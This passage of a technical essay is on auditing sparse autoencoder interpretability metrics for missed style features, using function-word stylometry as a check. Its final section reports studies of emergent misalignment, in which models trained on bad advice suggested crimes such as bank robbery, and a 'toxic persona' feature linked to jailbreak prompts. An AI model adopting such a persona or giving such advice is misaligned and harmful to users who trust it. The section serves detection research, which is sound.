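Jiang and colleagues also measured how well the labels of the top five features matched the intended difference. A language model gave 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for film genres. For the genres, the researchers compared descriptions of films in one genre with descriptions of other films. If topical labels were much better than labels for features of form, the genres should have scored higher than the tones.

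This is weak evidence against a large undercount at the labelling stage. The half mark was easy to get, because under the judge's instructions "uses archaic and poetic diction" counts as related to "has a named language of Korean". The genre test used existing descriptions of different films, unlike the tone test, which compared versions of the same response. The scores cover only the features that changed most. The search counted the documents in which a feature fired, so it could not find features that fire at least once in nearly every document, such as a detector for "the". Using average activation per token avoids this problem.

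The passages should also be equally long. Bhalla and colleagues noticed the effect of length when they used their temporal SAE to study an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot responses. They looked for features that were more active in the rejected responses. Some concerned crime or violence, as expected, but others had labels like "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases", which at first looked like noise.

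These features were related to length. In the first 1,000 pairs, rejected responses averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8. People often had to choose between a detailed, harmful answer and a short, irrelevant one, and they preferred the short one. A model trained on their choices could learn that brief, unhelpful replies are good. Bhalla and colleagues averaged each feature over the response, so longer responses did not automatically score higher, but a one-sentence reply has little room for transition words.

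In this case, a filter for features of form would have removed the clue to a flaw in the training data. The case also shows how a careless audit could mislabel a feature. If all the formal passages are longer than the casual ones, a feature that depends on length will look like a formality feature.

### Matching the two groups

Features of form may fire far more often than topical ones. If so, a metric that gives low scores to all frequent features will give low scores to more features of form, even if form itself has no effect on the score. The evaluator can check for this by pairing each feature of form with topical features that have a similar firing rate, or by weighting the topical features so that their firing rates have the same distribution as those of the features of form. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* used this kind of weighting to compare dictionaries of different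 sizes. Its main result, lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries, remained after the adjustment.

Matching features by frequency can also hide part of the undercount. Suppose a metric excludes formality features because they fire on more than 10% of tokens. If the evaluator compares them only with equally frequent topical features, the metric excludes those too, so the gap disappears even though the formality features are still missing. It is therefore best to report the gap both before and after matching. The unmatched gap measures how unevenly the metric treats the two groups, and the matched gap measures how much of that difference remains at equal frequency. Some dense features will have no topical counterpart and need a separate count.

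The two groups should also have similar effects on the model, in case the metric is simply rejecting features that do very little. To measure a feature's effect without using its label, the evaluator can remove it and see how far the model's predictions move:

$$\text{effect}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{w} p_t(w) \log \frac{p_t(w)}{q_t(w)}$$

Here *p*ₜ(*w*) is the probability that *w* is the next token at position *t* with the feature present, and *q*ₜ(*w*) is the probability without it. The average covers *n* positions in passages that activate the feature. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predictions do not change.

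*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure that needs no label. The researchers amplify a feature and record the change in *token confidence*, the negative average log-probability of the model's *k* most likely next tokens. Selecting features by the size of this change more than doubled the average steering score in all three models they tested, so the measure finds features with useful effects.

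Token confidence can miss changes in style, however, because it depends on how large the top probabilities are, not on which words have them. Suppose the model gives "kids" a probability of 0.6 and "children" 0.3, and a formality feature swaps the two probabilities. Token confidence stays the same, but the divergence is about 0.21. An evaluator who matched features on token confidence could wrongly conclude that the formality feature does nothing.

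### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 400 topical features and 200 features of form remain after matching, and the metric accepts 280 of the topical features and 60 of the features of form. The acceptance rates are 70% and 30%, so the undercount is 40 percentage points. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 0.08$$

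or about 8 points either way. Features of form make up 33% of the real features in this sample (200 of 600) but only 18% of the accepted ones (60 of 340). Someone who looked only at the accepted features would think the model represented much less about form than it does. The 33% depends on which texts the evaluator wrote and how the matching worked, so it is not an estimate for the whole dictionary.

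The total may combine two opposite errors. Suppose 50 of the 200 features of form are single-word detectors:

| Group | Real features | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Undercount, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical | 400 | 280 | 70% | Baseline |
| All features of form | 200 | 60 | 30% | 40 ± 8 |
| Single-word detectors | 50 | 45 | 90% | −20 ± 9 |
| Distributed style features | 150 | 15 | 10% | 60 ± 7 |

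The metric accepts single-word detectors more often than topical features but rejects nearly all distributed style features. If the dictionary had contained 100 single-word detectors and 100 distributed style features, and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, the overall undercount would have been only 20 points, although the metric would have been just as biased. The evaluator should therefore report the two kinds separately.

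The margins assume that the features are independent. Many SAEs contain near-duplicates, such as several features for formal prose that pass or fail the metric together, which make the true margins wider. Grouping features with similar decoder vectors and counting each group once would help. If the metric has no natural cutoff, the evaluator can repeat the calculation at several cutoffs to see whether the gap depends on which one is used.

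### Steering as a check on rejected features

In the example, the audit leaves 140 rejected features of form, and the evaluator may want separate evidence that they matter. Steering can provide it, because a feature that reliably makes text more formal when steered affects the model's output regardless of its label.

Steering tests often depend on the feature's label. Wang and colleagues used a standard test in which a judge rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the feature's concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero for the concept makes the score zero. The formality feature labelled "second-person recommendations" could change the register perfectly and still fail, because the judge would be looking for recommendations. A fairer test would show a judge the steered and unsteered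 texts without any label and ask what changed, with register and sentence structure among the suggested answers.

Wang and colleagues compared steering scores with autointerp scores across 90 SAEs for three models. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the two scores ranked about 65% of pairs of SAEs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, but around zero or slightly negative among some of the denser ones.

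Wang and colleagues then selected the features with the largest effect on token confidence and measured how much this improved each SAE's steering score. Interpretability did not predict the improvement (tau was −0.07, and the interval included zero). They compared whole SAEs, so their results do not show that any particular low-scoring feature steers well. They also did not separate form from topic. Still, the results give little reason to treat a low interpretability score as evidence that a feature has no effect.

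### Separating a bad label from a bad feature

A rejected feature may have no consistent pattern, or it may have a clear pattern and a poor label. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) uses four measures to distinguish these cases. *Clarity* is high if texts written to fit the label activate the feature more than random texts do. *Responsiveness* is high if natural texts that express the labelled concept activate it more than other texts do, and *purity* is high if few other texts activate it strongly. *Faithfulness* measures whether steering the feature produces more of the labelled concept. For example, one feature responds consistently to the phrase "under someone's belt" but is poorly labelled as "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high, but its clarity is low because texts written about belts rarely contain the phrase.

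Puri and colleagues assume that a concept is rare in ordinary text, which is reasonable for belts but not for formality. Their formula for clarity is

$$\text{clarity} = \left| 2 \times P(\text{concept text activates more than random text}) - 1 \right|$$

Suppose half of the random texts are formal, and a formality feature and its label are both perfect. A formal text written from the label will always activate the feature more strongly than an informal random text, but will do so only half the time against a formal one. The overall probability is 0.75, so clarity is 0.5, while an equally good feature for belts would score close to 1. Comparing formal texts with informal texts on the same topics, instead of with random texts, would remove this penalty. Faithfulness has the same weakness as other steering tests that rely on the label.

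### Feature sensitivity

A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of suitable new texts that activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* estimates this share without using a label. A language model reads 15 short passages that activate the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and writes new ones like them. The researchers then run the new passages through the model being studied and count how many activate the feature.

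A feature's sensitivity often doesn't match its autointerp score. Of 1,347 features with autointerp scores of at least 0.9, from a dictionary of about a million, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages. Features with high sensitivity and low autointerp scores are more useful for an audit. The researchers inspected such features, found that most seemed interpretable, and attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated scoring. A rejected feature of form is therefore worth re-examining if its sensitivity is high.

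The test itself has some topical bias. The paper describes the new passages as having "the same semantic properties" as the originals, but the prompt also mentions grammatical structures, punctuation and formatting. The prompt's only example of what to preserve is a set of passages that "differ in tone but share a topic". A formality feature would need an example of passages that differ in topic but share a tone, and adding one would be an easy improvement.

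Passage length is harder to fix, because the model gets only about ten tokens on each side of the activating token, probably too few for many distributed style features. When the researchers checked the method with human judges, the judges rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. But this check included only features with autointerp scores of at least 0.9. Nobody has shown that the generated passages are good imitations for style features that the metric has rejected.

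### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier. Bhalla and colleagues used probes to compare versions of their SAE, giving some probes only 1, 5, 10 or 20 features and others the full set. A probe has no built-in preference for topic, because the evaluator chooses the property it predicts, but that choice can introduce bias. Bhalla and colleagues tested for subject, source question and part of speech, but not for register.

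For the audit, the evaluator can train two probes to predict the form of each passage in the grid, one using every feature and the other using only the features that the metric accepted. The evaluator can then test both on topics they have not seen, so that they cannot rely on subject matter. If accuracy fell from 95% with every feature to 70% with the accepted ones (again, invented numbers), the accepted features would be missing much of what the dictionary records about form. This works even when a property such as part of speech is spread over a group of features and no single one is convincing.

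Limiting the probe to one feature would bring back a bias against such groups. A small fall in accuracy is hard to interpret, because a few features that the metric kept may be enough to identify the form, even if it rejected dozens of others. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, so it complements a steering test but cannot replace one.

### What can distort the result

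Changing the form of a text without changing its topic is difficult. A casual version of a medical leaflet may replace "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" and drop the dosage, and a feature for cardiology would then seem to respond to formality. The "funny" rewrites in the tone-shift study may have had this problem, since a joke about a party would activate a feature for young people's social activities. To check for changes in topic, the evaluator can train a classifier only on content words and test whether it can distinguish the two forms. It also helps to keep names, numbers and technical terms the same in both versions, and to use several writers, because a single language model may have habits that appear in every "casual" text.

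Using too few texts will produce false positives. Suppose an evaluator uses ten pairs and accepts any feature that moves in the same direction in all ten. A feature with no real response has a probability of 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, of passing. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, about 128 could pass by chance. A hundred pairs would allow a much stricter test.

Even with enough text, the evaluator should count all the comparisons when setting the significance threshold. At the usual 5% level, about 3,300 features in the same dictionary would pass by chance for each pair of forms. Requiring a 1% level on each half of the passages separately lowers the expected number to about 7, but testing 13 tones multiplies that number by 13.

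False features can make the undercount look larger or smaller than it is. If 40 of the 200 features of form in the worked example were false and the metric had correctly rejected them all, the true acceptance rate would be 60 out of 160, or 37.5%, and the undercount would be 32.5 percentage points instead of 40. False topical features would have the opposite effect. Because changes of form are often subtler than changes of topic, the list of features of form probably contains more errors, which would exaggerate the undercount.

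The most serious distortion comes from using a judge that shares the metric's bias. Suppose the evaluator uses a language model to confirm which features are real, and the model confirms a feature only when the activating passages have an obvious common element. It might confirm 80 of the 200 features of form, including 55 of the 60 that the metric accepted. The acceptance rate would then be 55/80, or 69%, and the measured undercount would shrink from 40 points to about 1. The evaluator should therefore decide which features are real from their responses to the matched texts and their measured effect on the model, and use a judge only to describe them afterwards.

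## Using function-word stylometry as an outside check

An audit with matched texts compares the features a metric accepts with other features in the same dictionary, so it cannot reveal a style that the whole dictionary lacks. Stylometry can provide a reference from outside the model because it needs only the texts, and it relies on words that topic-based scores tend to ignore. If counts of "the", "of" and "upon" can distinguish two sets of texts and the accepted features cannot, the evaluation has missed a difference between them.

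### Why function words identify authors

Writers need function words on every subject, and use them so often that a few pages are enough to estimate roughly how frequent the most common ones are in a writer's work. Gill and Swartz (2011) describe them as useful indicators of an author's unconscious preferences, since few people decide how often to write "of". Nerbonne notes in *The Exact Analysis of Text* (2007) that researchers have long looked for evidence that is frequent, easy to count and "relatively immune from conscious control". Whether writers pay no attention to these words is hard to test directly. A better argument for using them is that they help identify authors, as shown most famously with the *Federalist* papers.

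Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 Federalist essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians agreed on who had written most of them but disputed whether Hamilton or Madison had written twelve. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to settle the question by counting words. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words, while Madison used it about once per 6,000. Sentence length did not help distinguish them, because Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59.

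A word like "war" is much less reliable, because its rate depends on whether the paper is about armies or elections. Hamilton did not use it in 23 of 48 papers, but used it at least 14 times per 1,000 words in another.

A preliminary test showed how topical words can mislead. Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted 20 words using about half of the papers whose authors they knew, then scored the other half. The table gives the gap between the two authors' average scores, in standard deviations.

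| Words | Papers used to choose the words | New papers |
|---|---|---|
| upon | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| as, at, by, of, on, there | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| although, commonly, consequently, considerable, enough, while, whilst | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| would | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| innovation, language, vigor, voice | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| destruction | 1.3 | 0.3 |

"Innovation" and its group seemed to separate the first set of papers about as well as "although" and its group, but the "innovation" group lost two-thirds of its power on new papers. Anyone who picks the words that best separate two sets of texts therefore needs to test those words on new texts to find out whether the difference is real.

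The main study used 30 words and a probability for each. Suppose an author uses a word *μ* times per 1,000 words on average, and its occurrences are independent (a Poisson distribution). If the word appears *x* times in a paper of *w* thousand words, the evidence for Hamilton over Madison is

$$\log \frac{P(x \mid \text{Hamilton})}{P(x \mid \text{Madison})} = x \log \frac{\mu_H}{\mu_M} - w\,(\mu_H - \mu_M)$$

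In a simplified example, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per 1,000 words and Madison 0.5 times, and a 2,000-word paper contains it four times. The result is 4 log 0.5 + 0.5, or −2.27, which means odds of about 10 to 1 for Madison. If the words are also independent of one another, adding their results gives the evidence from the whole list.

All twelve disputed papers were attributed to Madison. The weakest case was No. 55, with odds of more than 200 to 1 in his favor. Eight common words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") contributed more to these results than "upon" did, and more than the rare words that only one of the authors tended to use.

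The attribution is more secure than the exact odds. Some words, such as "his", cluster more than a Poisson distribution predicts, so Mosteller and Wallace also used a distribution that allows for clustering. For one paper known to be Hamilton's, the two distributions gave odds that differed by a factor of about 22,000, though both favored Hamilton.

### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows later proposed a simpler measure, which Nerbonne describes as an average difference in z-scores over a set of frequent words. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a rate differs from its average across a collection of texts. When one subtracts one text's z-score from another's, the average cancels out, so *Burrows's Delta* for texts A and B is

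$$\Delta(A, B) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert f_i(A) - f_i(B) \rvert}{\sigma_i}$$

where *f* is the rate of word *i* in each text, *σ* is the standard deviation of that word's rate across the collection, and *n* is the number of words. The rates in this example are invented and are per 1,000 words.

| Word | Text A | Text B | Standard deviation | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
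| the | 60 | 58 | 8 | 0.25 |
| of | 30 | 29 | 5 | 0.20 |
| I | 5 | 15 | 4 | 2.50 |

Delta is (0.25 + 0.20 + 2.50) / 3, or 0.98, and "I" accounts for 85% of it. The cosine similarity of the raw rates gives a very different impression:

$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{60 \times 58 + 30 \times 29 + 5 \times 15}{\sqrt{60^2 + 30^2 + 5^2}\,\sqrt{58^2 + 29^2 + 15^2}} \approx 0.99$$

By this measure the texts are almost identical, although B uses "I" three times as often as A. If B had used "I" five times, the cosine would have been 1.00. Tripling the rate lowers it by only 0.01 because the large numbers for "the" and "of" dominate the calculation. A high raw cosine between the function-word rates of two personas is therefore weak evidence that they write alike.

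A Delta of 0.98 has no fixed meaning either, because the standard deviations depend on the collection. The useful comparison is between distances within a set and distances between sets. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, cite an earlier study by Rudnicka of texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. A random tenth of the ChatGPT texts was 0.92 from the full ChatGPT set and 1.49 from the Gemini set. A tenth of the Gemini texts was 0.84 from Gemini and 1.45 from ChatGPT. In that collection, 0.98 would be close to the distance between a model and a sample of its own writing. (The samples seem to have come from the full sets, which would make the distances within each model somewhat too small.)

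### Word order and content words

Delta ignores word order. Segarra, Eisen and Ribeiro (2014), in *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks*, instead recorded which function words tend to follow which. Within each sentence, every function word adds to its score for each function word up to ten places later. It adds 1 if that word comes next, 0.75 if it is two places later, 0.75² if it is three places later, and so on. Dividing each word's scores by their total turns them into shares.

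They illustrate this with a rhyme that begins "A swarm in May is worth a load of hay" and goes on to swarms in June and July, using a discount of 0.8 and a limit of four places. "A swarm in" appears three times, so "in" comes two places after "a" three times. Each occurrence counts 0.8, for a total of 2.4. "Of" comes two places after "a" once, in "a load of", for 0.8. The links from "a" therefore go 75% to "in" and 25% to "of".

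To compare an unknown text with an author's known writing, Segarra and colleagues calculate the relative entropy

$$H(P, Q) = \sum_{i,j} \pi_i\, P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

*P*ᵢⱼ is the share of links from word *i* to word *j* in the unknown text, *Q*ᵢⱼ is the same share for the author, and *π*ᵢ is the weight of word *i* in the unknown text's network. The sum is zero if the two patterns are identical, and the text is attributed to the author with the lowest sum.

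The networks were tested on 10,000-word texts, with two candidate authors from the nineteenth century and 100,000 words of known writing by each. They chose the wrong author 1.6% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the best method based on word rates. A vote between the networks and the two best rate methods lowered the error rate to 0.9%. Word order and frequency therefore carry partly different information, and two texts can have the same function-word rates but differ in style.

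In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much authors' writing habits depend on function words. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch for each of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Herman Melville and Mark Twain, on about 643,000 tokens of that author's books. They then measured how well each model predicted a book left out of training. They repeated this ten times with different held-out books and samples, and the model trained on the book's author always predicted it best.

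Next, they trained new models on reduced versions of the books. One version kept the function words and replaced all the remaining words with a single marker, another kept only the content words, and a third replaced each word with its part of speech.

| Text | Authors whose patterns the models reliably learned |
|---|---|
| Intact | 8 of 8 |
| Content words only | 6 of 8 |
| Function words only | 5 of 8 |
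| Parts of speech only | 3 of 8 |

Function words and content words each distinguished authors less well than intact text did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Some of the signal in the content words may come from recurring subjects and characters, since several authors wrote series. But content words also reflect style, such as a preference for "start" over "commence", which function-word counts miss. Function-word stylometry can therefore show that an evaluation missed a difference in style, but it cannot show that the evaluation caught every difference.

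### What stylometry finds in AI text

In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 100 human-written texts (50 college essays and 50 Wikipedia entries) with ChatGPT-3.5 texts on the same topics. They counted 27 function words that each occurred at least twice per 1,000 words, then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of word rates that vary most across a collection.

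The first combination separated the human texts, especially the essays, from ChatGPT's. The human texts had more "not", "that", "be", "this" and "is", while ChatGPT's had more "and". ChatGPT used fewer function words overall and more nouns, often joined in pairs by "and". Its style also varied less between genres. With one set of prompts, its essays and encyclopedia entries were indistinguishable on the first combination, while the human ones differed clearly. With a second set, ChatGPT's genres differed clearly too, but still less than the human ones.

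These results describe one old model. Rudnicka and Juzek argue that researchers too often treat such findings as facts about AI language in general. In 2026 they gave six models the same prompts that an earlier team had given six models in 2024. They then applied principal component analysis to the 150 most frequent words in the texts about health misinformation, using 10,000-word samples.

The main combination, which accounted for 38% of the variation, largely separated the two years. The words "and", "information" and "individuals" were more common in text from the 2024 models, while "because", "is", "not" and "but" were more common in text from the 2026 models. The one exception, Mistral-Nemo, fell on the 2024 side, which fits its release in mid-2024. ChatGPT's heavy use of "and" may therefore have been typical of its generation.

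Models of the same generation also differed from one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions per million words and GPT-5.4 Mini about 1,200. These habits seem stable. When Rudnicka and Juzek ran Mistral-7B twice with different random seeds, the two sets of texts scored 8.05 and 7.93 on the main combination, where models ranged from about −11 to +11. The original 2024 texts from that model scored 8.27.

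They conclude that each model has something like an *idiolect*, one speaker's language habits, but acknowledge that the term risks anthropomorphism. The evidence for stable differences is good, but not all of it concerns function words, because their list of 150 words also includes topical ones such as "misinformation", "vaccines" and "conspiracy". The models wrote about the same subject, but they could still have emphasised different parts of it.

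An idiolect in this sense is a default that instructions can change. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts and had them continue in the same style. They scored the continuations on six scales of register, each combining many grammatical features. Most models drifted in similar directions, for example toward a more informational style, but some reproduced the original style very closely. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore use the same prompts for both, because a difference in style may otherwise come from the instructions.

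### Length, genre, editing and translation

Short texts are the most common obstacle. The table shows how often the adjacency networks identified the right author, given 100,000 words of each candidate's known writing.

| Length of unknown text | 2 authors | 5 authors | 10 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 84% | 71% | 58% |
| 5,000 words | 94% | 89% | 84% |
| 25,000 words | 99% | 98% | 94% |

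The Delta example shows how short texts cause errors. If texts A and B are each 1,000 words long, they contain "I" 5 and 15 times. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard error of the difference is √(5 + 15), or about 4.5, so the gap of 10 is a little over two standard errors. In a list of 40 words, about one would show a gap that large by chance. With 10,000 words in each text, the standard error falls to 1.4 per 1,000 words, and the same difference in rate is about seven standard errors. Words that cluster, like "his", need even more text.

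Genre changes function-word habits too. Segarra and colleagues used their networks to correctly identify the genre of all 20 extracts they tested, ten from Shakespeare's history plays and ten from his comedies. The author still mattered more than the genre, since Shakespeare's comedies and histories differed less from each other than either group did from plays by Christopher Marlowe or George Chapman. They also left out "I", "you" and gendered pronouns, because these depend on who is narrating and whom the text is about. An evaluator can run the analysis with and without pronouns to see whether a difference depends on them.

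Style can shift within a text. Milička and colleagues split human texts in two and found that the second parts were on average more informational than the first. Comparing the openings of one set of texts with the endings of another could therefore show a difference due only to position in the text.

Editing by a language model can remove much of the stylometric signal. For *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories. On average, the share of function words fell by 8%, first-person pronouns by 9% and contractions by 31%. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change across 13 measures of style by about a third but made little difference to the loss of function words.

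Van Nuenen then used Delta to match each rewritten story to its original among all 300. Delta correctly matched 15.7% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 2.3% of Claude's and 0.3% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected from random guessing. The stories averaged only 244 words, and van Nuenen warns that Delta is poorly suited to such short texts. But an unchanged story would have matched itself perfectly, so the rewriting must have caused the failures. The test does not show whether an author would still be recognisable from many edited stories.

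Human editors cause similar problems. *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers*, a critique of the research on those essays, questions the choice of comparison texts. It also quotes an editor's remark that "nearly a thousand small changes" had made the essays clearer without altering their argument. Such changes are likely to involve function words. Quotation can also affect the results. Mosteller and Wallace got an unusually uncertain result for No. 20, one of three essays that Hamilton and Madison wrote jointly, and suspected that Madison had borrowed much of it from another writer.

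Translation mixes the author's habits with the translator's. Czech has no articles, for example, so someone translating from Czech into English has to supply every "the". Stropkay and colleagues chose authors who wrote in English to avoid this problem, and Milička and colleagues left translations out of their Czech collection. Neither team measured how large the effect is. If a model translates its output or writes in several languages, it is safest to compare texts within one language.

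### Running the check

The evaluator starts with two sets of texts that may differ in style, such as answers from two models, from two personas of one model, or from the same model when honest and when lying. As in the audit with matched texts, the two sets should have similar lengths and cover the same topics, since topical features alone could otherwise separate them. They should also match in genre and prompts.

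Individual answers are usually too short, so the evaluator can join answers from the same set into samples of about 5,000 words. This can show whether the sets differ, but not which set a single answer belongs to. The evaluator uses half of the topics to choose words and calculate their average rates in each set, and the other half for testing. The evaluator then assigns each test sample to the set whose average word rates are closer, as measured by Delta, and reports the share of samples assigned correctly.

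It is reasonable to count about 50 function words. In one of Segarra and colleagues' experiments, accuracy hardly changed between 42 and 66 function words. The evaluator should also standardise the punctuation before counting. Rudnicka and Juzek found eight characters used as apostrophes in their AI texts, and ordinary searches for contractions missed some of them.

Next, the evaluator runs the same test with SAE features in place of words, using a feature's average activation per token instead of a word's rate. A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, and an average over all of them would hide the few that differ between the sets. The evaluator can use the first half of the topics to choose the 50 features that best separate the sets, once from the accepted features and once from the full dictionary, and then use the second half to test whether the chosen features still separate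 them.

The table shows four possible results, with invented accuracies. Guessing gives 50%, and with 100 test samples, anything between about 40% and 60% could be chance.

| Function words | Accepted features | Full dictionary | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 91% | The metric rejected the features that carry the difference |
| 90% | 54% | 55% | The dictionary lacks the difference, or the model does not represent it at this layer |
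| 90% | 88% | 91% | The accepted features include enough to separate the sets |
| 53% | 54% | 85% | The sets differ in something other than function-word rates |

The first result is direct evidence of an undercount. The second result means the features are missing from the dictionary, so changing the metric would not help. If a probe on the model's raw activations separates the sets, the SAE lost the information. If the probe fails too, the evaluator can try another layer, since the words themselves must be available to the model near its input.

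Single-word detectors can produce the third result by themselves. If a feature fires with strength 1 on every "I" and nowhere else, its average activation per token equals the rate of "I". A metric that accepts such detectors and rejects every distributed style feature could therefore pass the check. To check for this, the evaluator can remove the single-word detectors from both the accepted features and the full dictionary, then repeat the test. If accuracy falls to 55% for the accepted features but stays at 85% for the full dictionary, the metric has rejected distributed features that separate the sets.

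When the accepted features fail, Delta also helps show where to look, because each word contributes a share of the distance. If "I" accounts for 85%, as in the example above, the evaluator can search the rejected features for those that fire on "I" or in first-person passages. If the distance is spread evenly over 30 words, a register feature is more likely, and the evaluator can look for rejected features whose average activation rises and falls with the frequencies of those words across samples.

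## Testing whether features of form reveal a change of persona

A language model can answer as a patient tutor, a pirate or a cartoon villain. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, define a persona as a consistent behavioral, epistemic or stylistic quality of a model's responses. A *persona shift* is a change in that quality from one set of responses to another. Further training, a long conversation or an instruction such as "be sarcastic" can cause one.

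A persona can change in *voice*, which is how the model talks, or in *values*, which determine what it recommends, refuses or treats as acceptable. A detector should detect both changes and distinguish them, because a sarcastic model can still give sound medical advice and a polite one can give dangerous advice. It should not flag a change of subject alone, since a model that moves from recipes to tax law activates different topical features while its persona stays the same.

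### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice and then asked it for quick ways to make money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

To find out what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features:

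1. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose across nine misaligned models.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features.
3. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They then labelled these ten from the passages that activated them most, and listed the words each one promotes.

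Labeling came last, so no feature could be rejected for having a dull label. Each feature below is numbered by its rank in the first step.

| Feature | Label | Some of the words it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | killing, attackers, assault |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | fake, pretend, Galileo |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | magically, idiot, hollywood |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | align, preferably, mission, cycles |
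| 249 | Understatement | casually, harmless, ordinary |
| 269 | Scathing review | miserable, pathetic, lousy |
| 274 | Conflict in fiction | punish, creepy, sinister |
| 340 | "What not to do" | polar, misuse, prematurely |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | liberated, otherwise, unlike |
| 573 | First-person narrative | relish, joy, paradox |

The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. It fires mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreak prompts that give the model a new persona. Steering with it makes GPT-4o talk like a comically evil character. This feature mixes style and content, but most of the others are easier to classify. Wang and colleagues connect six of them with sarcasm, directly or loosely, and feature 573 concerns the narrator's grammatical person, so at least seven of the ten are features of form.

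Wang and colleagues also note that many of the ten features track a property of a long stretch of text, and that the tokens they fire on have no obvious connection with the concept. A test based on word lists would probably reject features 89 and 401, whose words have little in common. If the researchers had first filtered their dictionary with such a test, they could have lost some of the features that best explained the model's behavior.

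The toxic persona feature can also be used to detect misalignment. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, although misalignment did not appear on the standard test until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Features for tone help show what kind of misalignment has developed. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement feature. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more satirical or absurd answers. Steering with feature 31 made GPT-4o state more falsehoods, which makes sense because sarcasm often involves saying the opposite of what one means. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more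 factual errors.

This search was designed to find causes of misalignment, so it could easily miss other signs of a new persona. If a feature made GPT-4o chattier without making it harmful, the third step would have removed it. The ranking also considered only features whose activation rose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a fairly easy case, since they already knew what misbehavior to look for. But when they ranked features on the training data alone, without the test prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100.

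### Choosing features by their labels

Later searches relied more on labels. A smaller replication trained two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on bad medical advice. The researchers measured how this training changed the activations at the last token before the model's reply. Of 131,072 features, they took the 200 whose directions best matched the change. For each model, they chose ten of these by hand, using Claude's labels, its ratings of each feature's relevance to misalignment, and a steering test on 32 multiple-choice questions. Switching off the ten features made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them.

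The chosen features also rose, though less, in a model trained on *good* medical advice, so a rise compared with the original model is not enough to show that the persona has turned bad. The features may have risen because the original chat model suppresses them so strongly that any further training brings them back a little.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with this by comparing a model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice in the same field. For feature *i*, the shift is

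$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{bad}} - Z_i^{\text{good}}$$

where *Z* is the feature's average activation over the tokens of the 44 test prompts. They did this for medical, legal and security advice in four models, and took the 200 features with the largest rises and the 200 with the largest falls in each field.

Most of these features seemed to have nothing to do with alignment. Many concerned the structure of prompts and conversations, or detected particular tokens. Vetter and colleagues read the labels and chose about 30 features per model to steer, prioritising labels about jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation, sarcasm, refusal and empathy. A feature labelled "function words" would have had little chance of being chosen. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that this selection is subjective and could overlook relevant features whose labels do not sound related to misalignment.

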